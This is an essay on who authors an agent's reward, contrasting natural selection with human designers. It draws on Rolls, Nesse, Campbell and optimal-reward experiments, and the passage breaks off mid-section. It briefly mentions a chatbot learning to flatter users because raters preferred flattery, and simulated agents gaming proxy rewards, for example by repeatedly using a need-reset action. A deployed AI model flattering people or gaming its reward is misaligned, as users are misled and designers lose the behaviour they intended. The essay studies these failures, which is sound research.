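# Natural selection and human designers as authors of an agent's reward

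## Rewards, fitness and intentions: the background

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from signals of good and bad. An agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, does something, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more or less likely to do it again. The reward function is the rule that determines what counts as a reward or penalty by assigning numbers to the agent's situations or actions, and the agent learns from these numbers. Natural selection produced the reward functions of animals, while people write or train those of artificial agents to get them to do a particular thing.

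Natural selection and human designers are both authors of rewards, where "author" means only the process or person that explains why a reward function has the content it has. An author in this sense does not need a mind. For example, sugar tastes good to monkeys because, over many generations, animals that liked sugar left more descendants than animals that did not.

### Learning from reward

Take a young monkey in a forest where one kind of tree bears sweet fruit. The first ripe fruit it bites is rewarding at once, with no lesson beforehand. The sight of the tree, on the other hand, means nothing to it yet. After a few good meals the monkey heads for such trees from a distance. Sweetness is a primary reward, one fixed before the individual learns anything. The tree has acquired a learned value, the worth an agent attaches to a thing because it predicts primary reward. (Psychologists speak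 of primary and secondary reinforcers.)

A simple rule captures the change in the monkey:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

Here V is the value of the tree to the monkey, r is the reward it just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a sweet meal gives a reward of 1 and α is 0.2, three sweet meals raise V from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. A visit when the tree is bare, so that r is 0, lowers V to about 0.39. If the tree bears fruit on half the monkey's visits, V eventually hovers around 0.5.

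A machine can learn in a similar way. Suppose a programmer gives a backgammon program 1 point for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Almost every move brings no reward, and the reward for a good early move may come dozens of turns later. The program therefore learns to predict the reward likely to follow each position. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the old position towards its estimate for the new one. Value spreads backwards from won games to the positions that lead to them, much as it spread from the fruit to the tree. A rise in the estimate can then reinforce a move immediately, before the game ends. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s.

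In the general case the agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and adjusts it to make its expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on.

This mathematics does not specify where the rewards come from. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Andrew Barto (2012) points out that any bounded rule that assigns numbers to situations will do, and counts this as a strength because it lets one theory serve many kinds of agent. It also leaves open who or what authors the reward. Barto warns that the theory's "agent" is only the part of an animal that learns from reward, and that the part that produces the reward signal is also inside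 the animal's nervous system. Strictly, then, the reward signal is what the monkey's brain produces when sugar reaches its tongue, rather than the fruit itself, and selection shaped the machinery that produces it.

### Rolls's theory of emotion

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has built a theory of emotion on the distinction between primary and learned rewards. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) sets out the current version, in which emotions are states that rewards and punishers elicit when they arrive, stop, or fail to arrive. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. A pleasant touch may bring happiness, and a fast-approaching bus may bring fear. An expected reward that never comes brings frustration or anger if the animal can do something about it, and sadness if it cannot.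 In this theory, motivation is the animal's state while it is working for the reward, before the outcome. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) cites versions of the core definition going back to 1999.

In this theory, an animal learns in two stages. It first links a sight, such as that of a fruit, with a primary reward, such as the fruit's taste. It then learns what to do to get the fruit. The first stage can be far quicker than the arithmetic above suggests, since a single tasting may be enough. The second often takes trial and error to find which action works.

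Rolls reserves the word "reward" for goals that an animal will pursue by arbitrary means. Food is a reward for a rat if an experimenter can train the rat either to raise or to lower its tail to get it, because no fixed link then connects the food to the movement. Light is not a reward in this sense for a single cell that swims towards it. To test whether a goal still controls an action, an experimenter can feed an animal as much of one food as it wants and then offer it the chance to work for more. If the animal stops at once, it was acting for the sake of the food, but if it carries on, the action has become a habit. Rolls now separates habits from emotion more sharply than before.

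Fitness is expected reproductive success, including, where relevant, the effect on relatives who share the same genes. Rolls's central evolutionary claim is that genes raise fitness largely by specifying goals and leaving the actions open. In *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, Rolls (2017) argues that making sweetness rewarding takes less genetic information than specifying a response to every edible thing, and that an animal with a goal can learn new ways of reaching it. Some responses are fixed, such as a chicken's pecking at grain, but fixed responses equip an animal poorly for a changing world.

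Rolls estimates that there are about 100 gene-specified primary reinforcers. The list in the 2023 paper includes sweet taste (a reward when energy is short), bitter taste (a punisher, since bitterness can indicate poison), the crying of an infant (a punisher to its parents) and novelty. Rolls writes in *Emotion and decision-making explained* (2014) that genes scale the different rewards so that an animal chooses each of them often enough for reproductive success. Hunger raises the reward value of food but not of water. Genes do not need to cover every case. An animal short of a vitamin may have no inborn liking for the food that contains it, but if it eats that food and feels better afterwards, it comes to prefer the taste.

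Rolls's definition of emotion is disputed, and he spends many pages arguing against rivals, including Antonio Damasio's proposal that feedback from the body guides decisions. The claim that genes specify goals could hold even if the definition failed, and it is the claim that bears on who writes a reward. The evidence is very strong that sweetness rewards an animal on first contact. But the figure of 100 is an estimate, and Rolls allows that some entries on the list may turn out to be learned. The entry for flowers, as a sign of fruit later in the season, has a question mark.

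Rolls also allows for behaviour that no gene-specified reward explains. People can reason through several steps and choose a plan that doesn't benefit their genes, such as having no children to devote themselves to science or music.

### From target to reward to behaviour

A reward function stands between two other things. Behind it is a target, which is what the reward stands in for. In front of it is the behaviour that the agent learns. The same chain runs through both kinds of authorship:

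| | Natural selection | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Fitness | The designer's intention |
| **Reward function** | Sweet taste is rewarding when energy is low | A score, or a model that predicts human ratings |
| **Learned behaviour** | Foraging where sweet fruit grows | The agent's conduct after training |

In natural selection, the step from target to reward function takes generations. Animals vary in how rewarding they find sugar, the variation is partly heritable, and animals with some variants leave more offspring than others. The step from reward function to behaviour takes place within one life. A monkey has to learn where the nearest fruit tree is, because its genes don't contain that information, and it does so without computing its fitness.

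Barto describes the two steps as parallel. A thing acquires learned value because it predicts primary reward in an individual's experience, and a thing becomes a primary reward because it predicted reproductive success over many generations. The two processes can pick up different regularities. If food tends to occur in places with certain lasting features, selection may make those features rewarding in themselves. But it will not make a particular hillside rewarding unless that hillside has provided food for many generations. Otherwise, an individual has to learn the hillside's value from its own experience, through within-lifetime learning.

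A human designer starts with a goal, such as a language model that gives sound medical advice. The designer needs a procedure that gives each answer a numerical score, and training then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Unlike natural selection, the designer can picture the desired behaviour before any agent exists.

Both steps can go wrong, whether natural selection or a human designer shapes the reward. The reward function may capture the target badly, and the agent may learn something other than what the reward favours. The first problem is nearly always present to some degree, because an agent can seldom sense the target itself in time to learn from it. The agent usually senses a proxy instead, which is rewarded because it accompanied the target in the conditions where the reward took shape. Sweetness and a high rating from a human judge are both proxies.

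### The forms of designed reward in 2026

Designers of language models now use four main kinds of reward, often in combination. The simplest is a hand-written score, for which an engineer chooses what to count and how much weight to give each part. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that search for evidence and write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to a report's content, 0.2 to its format, 0.2 to its citations and 0.1 to its use of search. These weights are judgements about what matters. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a report that gains 0.1 on content and loses 0.3 on citations gets a slightly lower total.

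When nobody can write down what makes an answer good, designers can ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer these raters would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. *C2* (2026) describes such models as learned proxies for human preferences. The designer chooses the raters and the training method, but the reward itself is encoded in a trained network that no one wrote line by line.

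A computer can check the results of some tasks directly. *RubricHub* (2026) gives the standard examples: whether a program passes its unit tests and whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts these automatic checks, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can verify, with reward models, which apply to almost any task but can be opaque.

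Written rubrics occupy the ground between them. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and a judge (usually another language model) decides which criteria the answer meets. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use this formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe faults carry negative weights. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and −4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that does the first two without stating a wrong dose earns 8/8, or 1. An answer that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

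The judge can also make the reward differ from what the designer intended, since it can misread an answer even when the rubric is sound. Plesner and colleagues trained small language models with a range of judges and graded the results with three stronger ones. A judge that agreed more closely with the strong graders did not always produce a better model. On one set of medical tasks, the same model scored 0.46 after training with one judge and 0.37 after training with another, although the second judge agreed more with the strong graders. Training can evidently tolerate some imperfection in the judge, but the smallest model ended up well below its starting level after training with a very weak one. The strong graders are also imperfect, because no one has a perfect judge of medical advice.

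Rubrics have also spread beyond research experiments. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all point to rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the documentation is often incomplete. GLM-5's criteria include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Authorship is also becoming less direct. *C2* notes that most rubric methods take their rubrics from either human annotators or proprietary models. A language model may therefore now draft the rubric used to train another, though people still choose the drafting model and decide whether to use its output.

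### What turns on the author

A person's liking for sugar can ruin their teeth, and a chatbot can learn to flatter its users because raters preferred flattery. In both cases, the agent learned from a reward that had bad results. The chatbot's designers had an intention that their reward failed to capture, but natural selection has no intentions. This difference raises the questions of whether the two failures should go by the same name and whether a reward can be mistaken if nobody meant anything by it.

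Designers and natural selection also differ in how they revise a reward and in which problems they can leave uncorrected. A designer who notices the flattery can change the reward and retrain the model. Selection changes a reward only when heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave, so damage that does not affect reproduction leaves the reward unchanged.

Natural selection shaped humans' primary rewards, but humans pursue many things that do nothing for their fitness. Some people take this as a warning about artificial agents, whose rewards people design. Is natural selection similar enough to human design for this inference to hold?

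## What foresight adds to the writing of a reward

One test of whether a process or person is the author of a reward is whether the reward would have been different if that process or person had favoured something else. If sugar had contained no energy, monkeys that liked it would have left no more descendants than other monkeys, and sweetness would probably not be a reward. If an engineer had wanted short medical answers rather than thorough ones, the rubric would have had different weights. A typist who copies the rubric into a file fails the test, because the typist's wishes do not affect the weights.

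In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), the computer scientist Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon treat the origin of rewards as a gap in the theory of reinforcement learning. They trace the rewards of artificial agents to engineers' decisions, and those of animals to evolution across generations. Engineers supply the main objective and often some auxiliary ones, a few of which they borrow from the psychology of curiosity and other intrinsic motives. They even generate some rewards at random, with no interpretable principle, in which case they choose the procedure but hardly the particular numbers. Similarly, in evolution, a gene variant that makes some smell slightly pleasant can spread through a small population by luck.

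### Four differences between the authors

Before writing a reward, a designer already has a target in mind or in a written specification. This target guides the writing, and the designer can compare the finished reward with it. In a population of monkeys, nothing represents reproductive success, but the likings of monkeys that leave more descendants become more common. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he saw no more design in natural selection than in the course of the wind (quoted in *Can Evolved Biological Teleology Provide Evidence of Design?*). The biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) considers Darwin's greatest accomplishment to be explaining the functional organisation of living things without an external agent. Hamidi and Deacon note that even the word "search" can mislead when used for evolution, because it suggests that somebody knows beforehand what the search is for.

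A designer may have only a vague idea of the target. A team that trains a reward model on human choices, for example, may have no idea of a good answer beyond "what these raters prefer". The ability to picture a target also had to arise somehow. If every design needed a designer, the designer would need one too, and so on. The essay *The Wonder of Evolution* credits natural selection with ending this regress, because selection is a stupid and inefficient process that works anyway.

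A designer can also judge some rewards by arithmetic, before any model has trained on them. In the earlier example of a medical rubric, an answer that advises urgent care (5 points) but states a wrong dose (−4) scores 0.125. An empty answer scores 0, so the rubric ranks a dangerous answer above a useless one. A penalty of −6 would reverse that ranking, since (5 − 6)/8 is −0.125. But an answer with a wrong dose that also asks about medicines would still score (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25. Only a penalty larger than 8 puts every answer with a wrong dose below the empty one. Selection, by contrast, can't favor one liking for sugar over another until animals with those likings have lived and either bred or failed to breed.

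Hamidi and Deacon give three conditions under which looking ahead finds a solution quickly. The agent needs a sufficiently accurate model of its environment, a way to represent possible solutions, and a feasible way to check them that takes few resources. Designers meet all three conditions when working out the rubric's arithmetic, but not when predicting what a language model will learn from it, because nobody has a good enough model of training. Designers therefore also use trial and error.

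Representing a target and judging variants in advance are separate abilities. A dog breeder who wants puppies that love to fetch has a clear target, and over the years may well change what dogs find rewarding. But the breeder has to produce the puppies to see which ones fetch. The breeder therefore has a target, as a designer does, but mostly tests variants the way natural selection does.

Designers can record their reasons and undo their changes. An engineer who sets a penalty at −9 can note beside it that a penalty of −4 let dangerous answers outscore empty ones. If the new penalty leads the model to avoid mentioning doses altogether, the team can restore the old file. A genome contains no such notes, and selection has no store of earlier versions. The ancestors of modern birds lost a gene for the receptor that most mammals use to taste sugar. Hummingbirds live on nectar, but their lineage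 never regained that gene. Maude Baldwin and colleagues showed in 2014 that hummingbirds taste sugar with a modified version of the receptor that detects savoury tastes in other animals. An old variant can become common again if some members of a population still carry it, but once it has gone, a new mutation has to supply it or a substitute.

Designers can sometimes restore an earlier reward without having a record of the reasons behind it. For example, a team can restore last week's reward model by copying a file, but its parameters contain no statement of why it scores one answer above another.

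Finally, a reward may have several authors whose interests diverge. An infant's cry is a punisher for its mother, who can end it by feeding the infant. Robert Trivers's *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) explains why selection on infants and selection on mothers can favour different behaviour. Suppose extra milk raises the infant's expected number of offspring by b and lowers that of a future full sibling by c. A rare gene in the infant has an even chance of being in the sibling too, so selection on infants favours demanding the milk when b > c/2. A rare gene in the mother has an even chance of being in either child, so selection on mothers favours giving the milk only when b > c. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.4, selection favours infants that demand the milk and mothers that withhold it. Both pressures will affect how unpleasant a mother finds the cry.

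Teams within a company may also disagree about a reward, as when a safety team wants a heavy penalty for wrong doses and a sales team wants answers that customers enjoy. But they can state their aims, argue about the weights and appeal to a manager. Genes can't negotiate, so the outcome depends on which variants spread. This difference comes from people's foresight, which is separate from the number of authors, since a lone hobbyist and a divided company both have it.

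### Rolls's robot and the animal

In *The Brain, Emotion and Depression*, Rolls (2018) contrasts design by an external agent with evolution by natural selection. In his example of design, an engineer decides that a robot on an assembly line should take a nut from a box and fasten it to a bolt, and gives it the sensors and arm it needs. The robot doesn't have to discover its goal because the engineer has defined it, along with the movements. An animal has no outside engineer to give it a job. It has to eat, drink, keep warm, avoid predators and find mates, and natural selection has produced separate rewards and punishers for these contributions to fitness. The animal then has to weigh the rewards available at any moment against what it would take to get them, choose one, and find an action that will obtain it.

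Rolls's contrast between natural selection and an engineer is sound within limits, but it combines two differences. One is whether the author has a job in mind, and the other is whether the author specifies movements or goals. Rolls's engineer specifies movements, and his natural selection specifies goals. Yet a chicken's pecking is a movement that selection specified, and a designer who trains a language model on a rubric specifies a goal and leaves the model to learn how to reach it. In that respect the designer resembles Rolls's natural selection more than his engineer, and the remaining difference is that the designer chose the job.

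### Nesse on "tacit creationism"

Rolls also writes of "the design of brains" in *The Neuroscience of Purpose, Meaning, and Morals* (2018), and calls people "goal-seeking machines" that work in the interests of their genes. Some biologists object to this kind of language. Randolph Nesse, in *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, argues that many scientists who would never credit a deity with the design of organisms still view organisms as if they were designed machines. Nesse, who works on evolution and medicine at Arizona State University, lists these differences:

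| Machines | Organisms |
|---|---|
| Serve specific purposes that a designer envisioned | Have bodies that selection shaped to maximise gene transmission |
| Have one normal structure, which blueprints define | Have no single normal DNA code or form for the species |
| Come from a process that aims at identical copies | Develop partly by chance, so that even genetically identical individuals vary |
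| Have distinct parts with specific functions | Have parts that mostly serve several functions, and functions, such as fighting infection, that many parts share |
| Are likely to malfunction when one part fails, unless there is a backup | Often keep working when one gene fails, because their systems are intermeshed |
| Allow a description in terms of parts and connections | Have indistinct parts with myriad causal connections, which frustrate simple description |

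Nesse notes that a car or a saw benefits its designers and users, who can generally expect it to be useful and free of trouble. Selection favours a tendency that increases reproduction even if it damages health, so he thinks people are mistaken to expect it to make organisms healthy, happy and long-lived. Bodies work so well for so long because health often helps reproduction. But young men in modern societies die at three times the rate of young women, which he connects with selection for competitive drive at the expense of caution and the capacity to heal. He applies the same reasoning to feelings. Intense striving for status may improve a person's reproductive prospects while making that person miserable, and romantic passion distorts judgement in ways that people often regret. Nesse concedes that machines are sometimes costly for similar reasons, and mentions the huge tail fins of Cadillacs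 from 1959 to 1969, which existed only for appearance and status.

Nesse warns emotion researchers that they have been looking for answers that don't exist. They have proposed four basic emotions, or six, or eight arranged in four pairs, as if they were counting the parts of an engine. Nesse expects many overlapping states with several functions each, and compares them to blues, jazz, and rock and roll, which have clear prototypes but no sharp boundaries. He also warns against expecting all the components of an emotion to appear together. Switching a car to economy mode makes the same adjustments every time, but a person may show other signs of an emotion without consciously feeling it, and Nesse sees no reason to assume that this is a malfunction. He suggests that researchers ask instead how emotions came to exist and in which situations they gave a selective advantage.

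Nesse argues persuasively against simple lists of emotions, but his explanation of why researchers came to want them is less well supported. He grants that the old questions may just need more work, and he offers no evidence that researchers who avoid the machine picture agree more often. He also acknowledges that simplification has other causes, including the need to teach material that students can remember.

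Asking what an engineer would do can help us form hypotheses. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* lists the features of emotions partly by considering what an artificial system would need for emotions to do their job. On this account, their job is to control behaviour when reflexes are too rigid and deliberate planning is too slow. The list also draws on features shared by undisputed emotions, such as defensive and aggressive states. Nesse's objection would apply if someone then treated the listed features as separate parts.

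Three of these criticisms don't apply to Rolls. He recognizes who benefits, saying repeatedly that gene-specified rewards serve the genes and that people's reasoned plans may not. He also allows for more than one normal set of values. In *Neuroculture* (Rolls, 2012), he expects people to differ in what they find beautiful, partly because evolution by natural selection requires genetic variation. Finally, his theory derives a very wide range of emotions, rather than a small basic set, from combinations of factors such as which reward is involved, how intense it is, and whether the person can do anything about losing it.

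The charge applies more strongly to Rolls's inventory of about 100 primary reinforcers, if one reads it as a parts list. "Sweet taste" and "novelty" are convenient names, but selection may not have produced a separate mechanism for each. Rolls also assigns the learning of rewards to structures such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, and the learning of actions to others such as the cingulate cortex. Nesse criticises neuroanatomy courses for teaching this way, for example by calling the hippocampus "the seat of memory". Decades of evidence from recordings and brain damage support Rolls's assignments, so they aren't products of a metaphor, but they could still divide the functions too neatly.

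Nesse's table is a poor guide to designed rewards. Only its first row is about the author, and the rest describe what the author produced. A modern reward model mostly fits the table's description of an organism. Its parts don't have one function each, two training runs that start from different random numbers yield different networks, and nobody can describe it fully by listing its components. Yet people built it for a purpose, so a tangled structure doesn't show that an author lacked foresight.

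### Campbell and the blindness of thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human thinking, including creative thought, depends on trial and error. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he wrote that every real gain in knowledge requires a way of producing variants, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the ones selected. On this view, an engineer who thinks of a good reward has usually thought of several bad ones first, many of which they never wrote down.

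Campbell called variation "blind" when the right variants are no more likely than the wrong ones to appear when they are needed. Blind variation need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a regular pattern is blind in this sense, because it is no more likely to point at a given spot when an aircraft is there.

In this theory, foresight is a less risky kind of trial. A person who imagines crossing a river on a rotten log tests the plan against memory and a mental picture of the log instead of stepping onto it. The test works only because the mental picture resembles the world, and Campbell held that this resemblance came from earlier blind trials by the individual or its ancestors.

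One objection to Campbell's thesis is that experts don't produce ideas blindly. The engineer who wanted every answer with a wrong dose to score below zero didn't need to try −5, −6 and −7 in turn, because solving an inequality gave the value. Campbell could reply that algebra is old knowledge, which people once gained by trial, and that thought is blind only where existing knowledge runs out. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis much weaker, because it comes close to saying that nobody can know in advance what nobody yet knows. It also leaves a large difference between natural selection and the engineer, who can use a great deal of existing knowledge to discard most bad rewards with a little thought.

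### Evolution as a learner

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry approach the contrast from the other side. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), they argue that evolution can do some of what learning systems do, including using past experience to produce better variants in future. The simplest link is arithmetical. If the carriers of a gene variant pass it on faithfully, then

new share = old share × (carriers' fitness ÷ average fitness)

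Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its average probability)

Suppose 20% of monkeys strongly like sugar and leave 3 offspring each, while the rest leave 2. The average is 2.2, and the share of sugar-lovers rises to 0.2 × 3/2.2, or about 27%. Similarly, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 20% and makes the evidence 1.5 times as likely as its rivals do, its probability rises to about 27%. Hamidi and Deacon cite work by Dániel Czégel and colleagues that develops this correspondence.

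Watson and Szathmáry's more surprising claim is that past selection can influence which variants arise. Genes regulate one another, and selection can change these connections. If long front legs have always been useful together with long back legs, and short with short, selection will tend to favour developmental connections that make the two lengths vary together. A single mutation can then lengthen all four legs, and mismatched legs seldom arise. The mutation is still accidental, but its likely effects reflect what worked in the past. If new conditions resemble the old ones in structure, a population can adapt to them faster than it could by trying every combination, much as a trained network can handle examples that weren't in its training data. The same could be true of rewards. If sweet and fatty foods had always become more valuable in the same seasons, selection might have linked an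 animal's liking for one with its liking for the other. Whether this happened in any real animal is an open question.

Selection may also operate within one lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon describe an established case, the immune system, which recombines stretches of DNA partly at random. Selection among the results lets the body recognise substances that neither the individual nor any ancestor has met. Szathmáry and others have proposed that something similar happens in the brain. In one of their models, networks of neurons produce patterns of activity that encode possible solutions to a problem, and better patterns are copied into neighbouring networks. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that such patterns could also encode reward functions, in which case an animal's brain might evolve new rewards during its life. They say that these mechanisms are hypothetical. If they exist, we can't distinguish selection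 from learning just by whether a change happens across generations or within a lifetime.

Hamidi and Deacon nevertheless distinguish fitness from an engineer's objective. Many training methods calculate how each small change to a network would affect its score, then adjust the network to improve that score. Natural selection involves no such calculation. In their account, an organism meets many requirements at once, such as flight, vision and hearing, by passing the minimal test of surviving to reproduce. But "minimal" understates the test in most natural populations. A bird that raises six chicks contributes three times as many to the next generation as a bird that raises two, although both have survived to reproduce.

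Evolution is blind only in the sense that future conditions can't influence which variants arise or spread. Past conditions can influence both. A designer's foresight is also modest. It consists of comparing possible rewards with a represented target and rejecting some before any agent learns from them. The designer may have found those rewards by trial and error, and the comparison may be wrong, but a designer can still write a penalty for an accident that has never happened. Selection can't favour a new fear until animals without it have fared worse, although a fear that evolved in response to older dangers may happen to cover a new danger.

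## Why the best reward is usually not the goal itself

A chess program rewarded only for winning would get little guidance, because it would win too rarely. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that it might help to reward capturing the opponent's queen as well, even though the designer only cares about winning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning instead advises designers to use the reward to convey what they want the agent to achieve and leave out how to achieve it, which would mean rewarding the chess program only for winning.

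Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this observation into a general question in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They asked which reward an agent should have if all that matters is how well its life turns out by some outside standard.

### The optimal reward

Their definition starts with an agent A that learns in a particular way. There is a set R of reward functions that A could have, and a distribution P of environments in which it might find itself. A fitness function F assigns a number to h, the complete history of one life. The optimal reward is then

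r* = the r in R that makes E[F(h)] largest

where E is the average over environments drawn from P and over the lives that A might lead in them while learning from r.

The optimal reward is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness. To find it, an experimenter picks a candidate reward r, draws an environment, puts a newborn agent there and lets it learn from r for its whole life. The experimenter scores that life with the fitness function F, then repeats the process in many environments and averages the scores. The experimenter does the same for every other candidate and keeps the one with the highest average. The agent learns only from r and never receives F as such.

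F can be any score, and here it stands in for reproductive success. One candidate reward is the fitness the agent gains at each moment. If F counts children, for example, this fitness-based reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. If R includes it, the optimal reward can't do worse, because the search would select the fitness-based reward if nothing beat it. Experiments have to determine whether another reward does beat it, and by how much.

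### The hungry-thirsty experiment

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions are fixed within a life but vary between lives. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one time step. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. A life lasts 75,000 steps. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger, so drinking raises fitness only by letting the agent eat.

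The candidate rewards depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so each consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row has the most influence on what it learns about water. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst this way, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

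A reward for fitness alone doesn't depend on thirst. An agent learning from it gets a higher reward only after it finds the water, drinks, reaches the food before thirst returns, and eats. The value of the meal then has to spread back to the drink, one step at a time. The best reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as the agent drinks, even if the agent has never found the food.

The simplest fitness-based rewards, which give a positive number for being free of hunger and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was because they included no negative numbers. The agent's first estimates of value are close to 0, so a small penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which leads it to explore.

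After learning, the agent travels back and forth between food and water. Water is useful in every environment, so the search could build a preference for it into the reward. But the water's location varies, so each agent has to learn where it is, as a monkey learns where fruit trees are.

### A bird looking for worms

The gap between the best reward and the fitness-based one can be far larger. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) put a simulated bird on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor. As soon as the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can sense a worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

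The bird keeps count of what has followed each action in each situation and uses these counts to plan. However, it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The candidate rewards have the form

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. If it repeats an action at once, c is 1 and the second term is 0. After a gap of 10 steps, the term is 0.9 × b. A high b therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately.

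| Reward | a | b | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its counts led it to expect food where it had found food before, but the new worm was always somewhere else. The best reward gave most of its weight to novelty, which made the bird explore the corridors systematically. The reward still needed some weight on eating, because otherwise the bird would have eaten a worm only as a form of exploration.

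### Why limited agents need proxies

In both experiments, the fitness-based reward favours the right behaviour. An ideal learner with that reward would fetch water when thirsty, or check the corridors in turn. The actual agents fell short because of how they learned and how long they lived.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied one such limit. They let the bird see the worm from anywhere but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. When it couldn't plan at all, the bird moved randomly whatever its reward. With 8 steps of planning, the most it ever needed, it did as well as possible when eating was its only reward. In between, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

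An agent with no limits would not need a proxy reward. It would always find the best behaviour for whatever reward it had, so no other reward could serve the goal better than rewarding the goal itself.

The best proxy also depends on what the agent is bad at. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. When its only reward was for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions were often wrong. With this reward, the bird took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. Sorg compares such a penalty to anxiety. The same reward worked well on another grid, where a fan blew the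 bird away from its food. The bird averaged 0.0782 there, compared with 0.0806 under the best reward found for that grid and 0.0335 when rewarded only for eating.

A short life also limits what an agent can learn. With enough time in an unchanging world, the learning method in the hungry-thirsty experiment would find the best behaviour for a fitness-based reward, but fitness depends on the whole life, including the part spent learning. The 2010 paper includes a world where food comes in boxes, which stay empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for most other situations. The agent therefore learned to open boxes long before they contained anything, and could start eating as soon as food appeared. An agent with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Singh and colleagues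 suggest that this explains why evolution would make play and exploration rewarding in themselves. Such a reward helps only because all the environments have something in common, since a liking for opening boxes would be useless to an agent whose food might be anywhere.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. Badly chosen hints can do harm. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that went round in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away. Ng's method prevents this, but it can't help the bird that forgets which corridors it has checked. The bird's faulty predictions make a behaviour that leaves it stuck seem like the best way to get worms, and hints of Ng's kind don't change which behaviour seems best.

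Limits can also spoil a reward that looks sound in theory. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to reach a goal behind a locked door. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs, which grew over time. One action set all three needs to zero. Each need started at 0.5, and Metoyer measured their total as the sum of their squares, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Any growth in the needs counted against the agent, so an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more, so the best behaviour for this reward included reaching the goal.

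But a standard learning algorithm succeeded at the task in only 2 of 80 runs when the reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, it succeeded in every run. A designer who only worked out which behaviour the reward favoured would have missed the problem.

### When the best reward opposes the goal

In Sorg's fishing experiment, an agent can eat worms or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, partly because the agent has to avoid eating the bait on the way. Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths:

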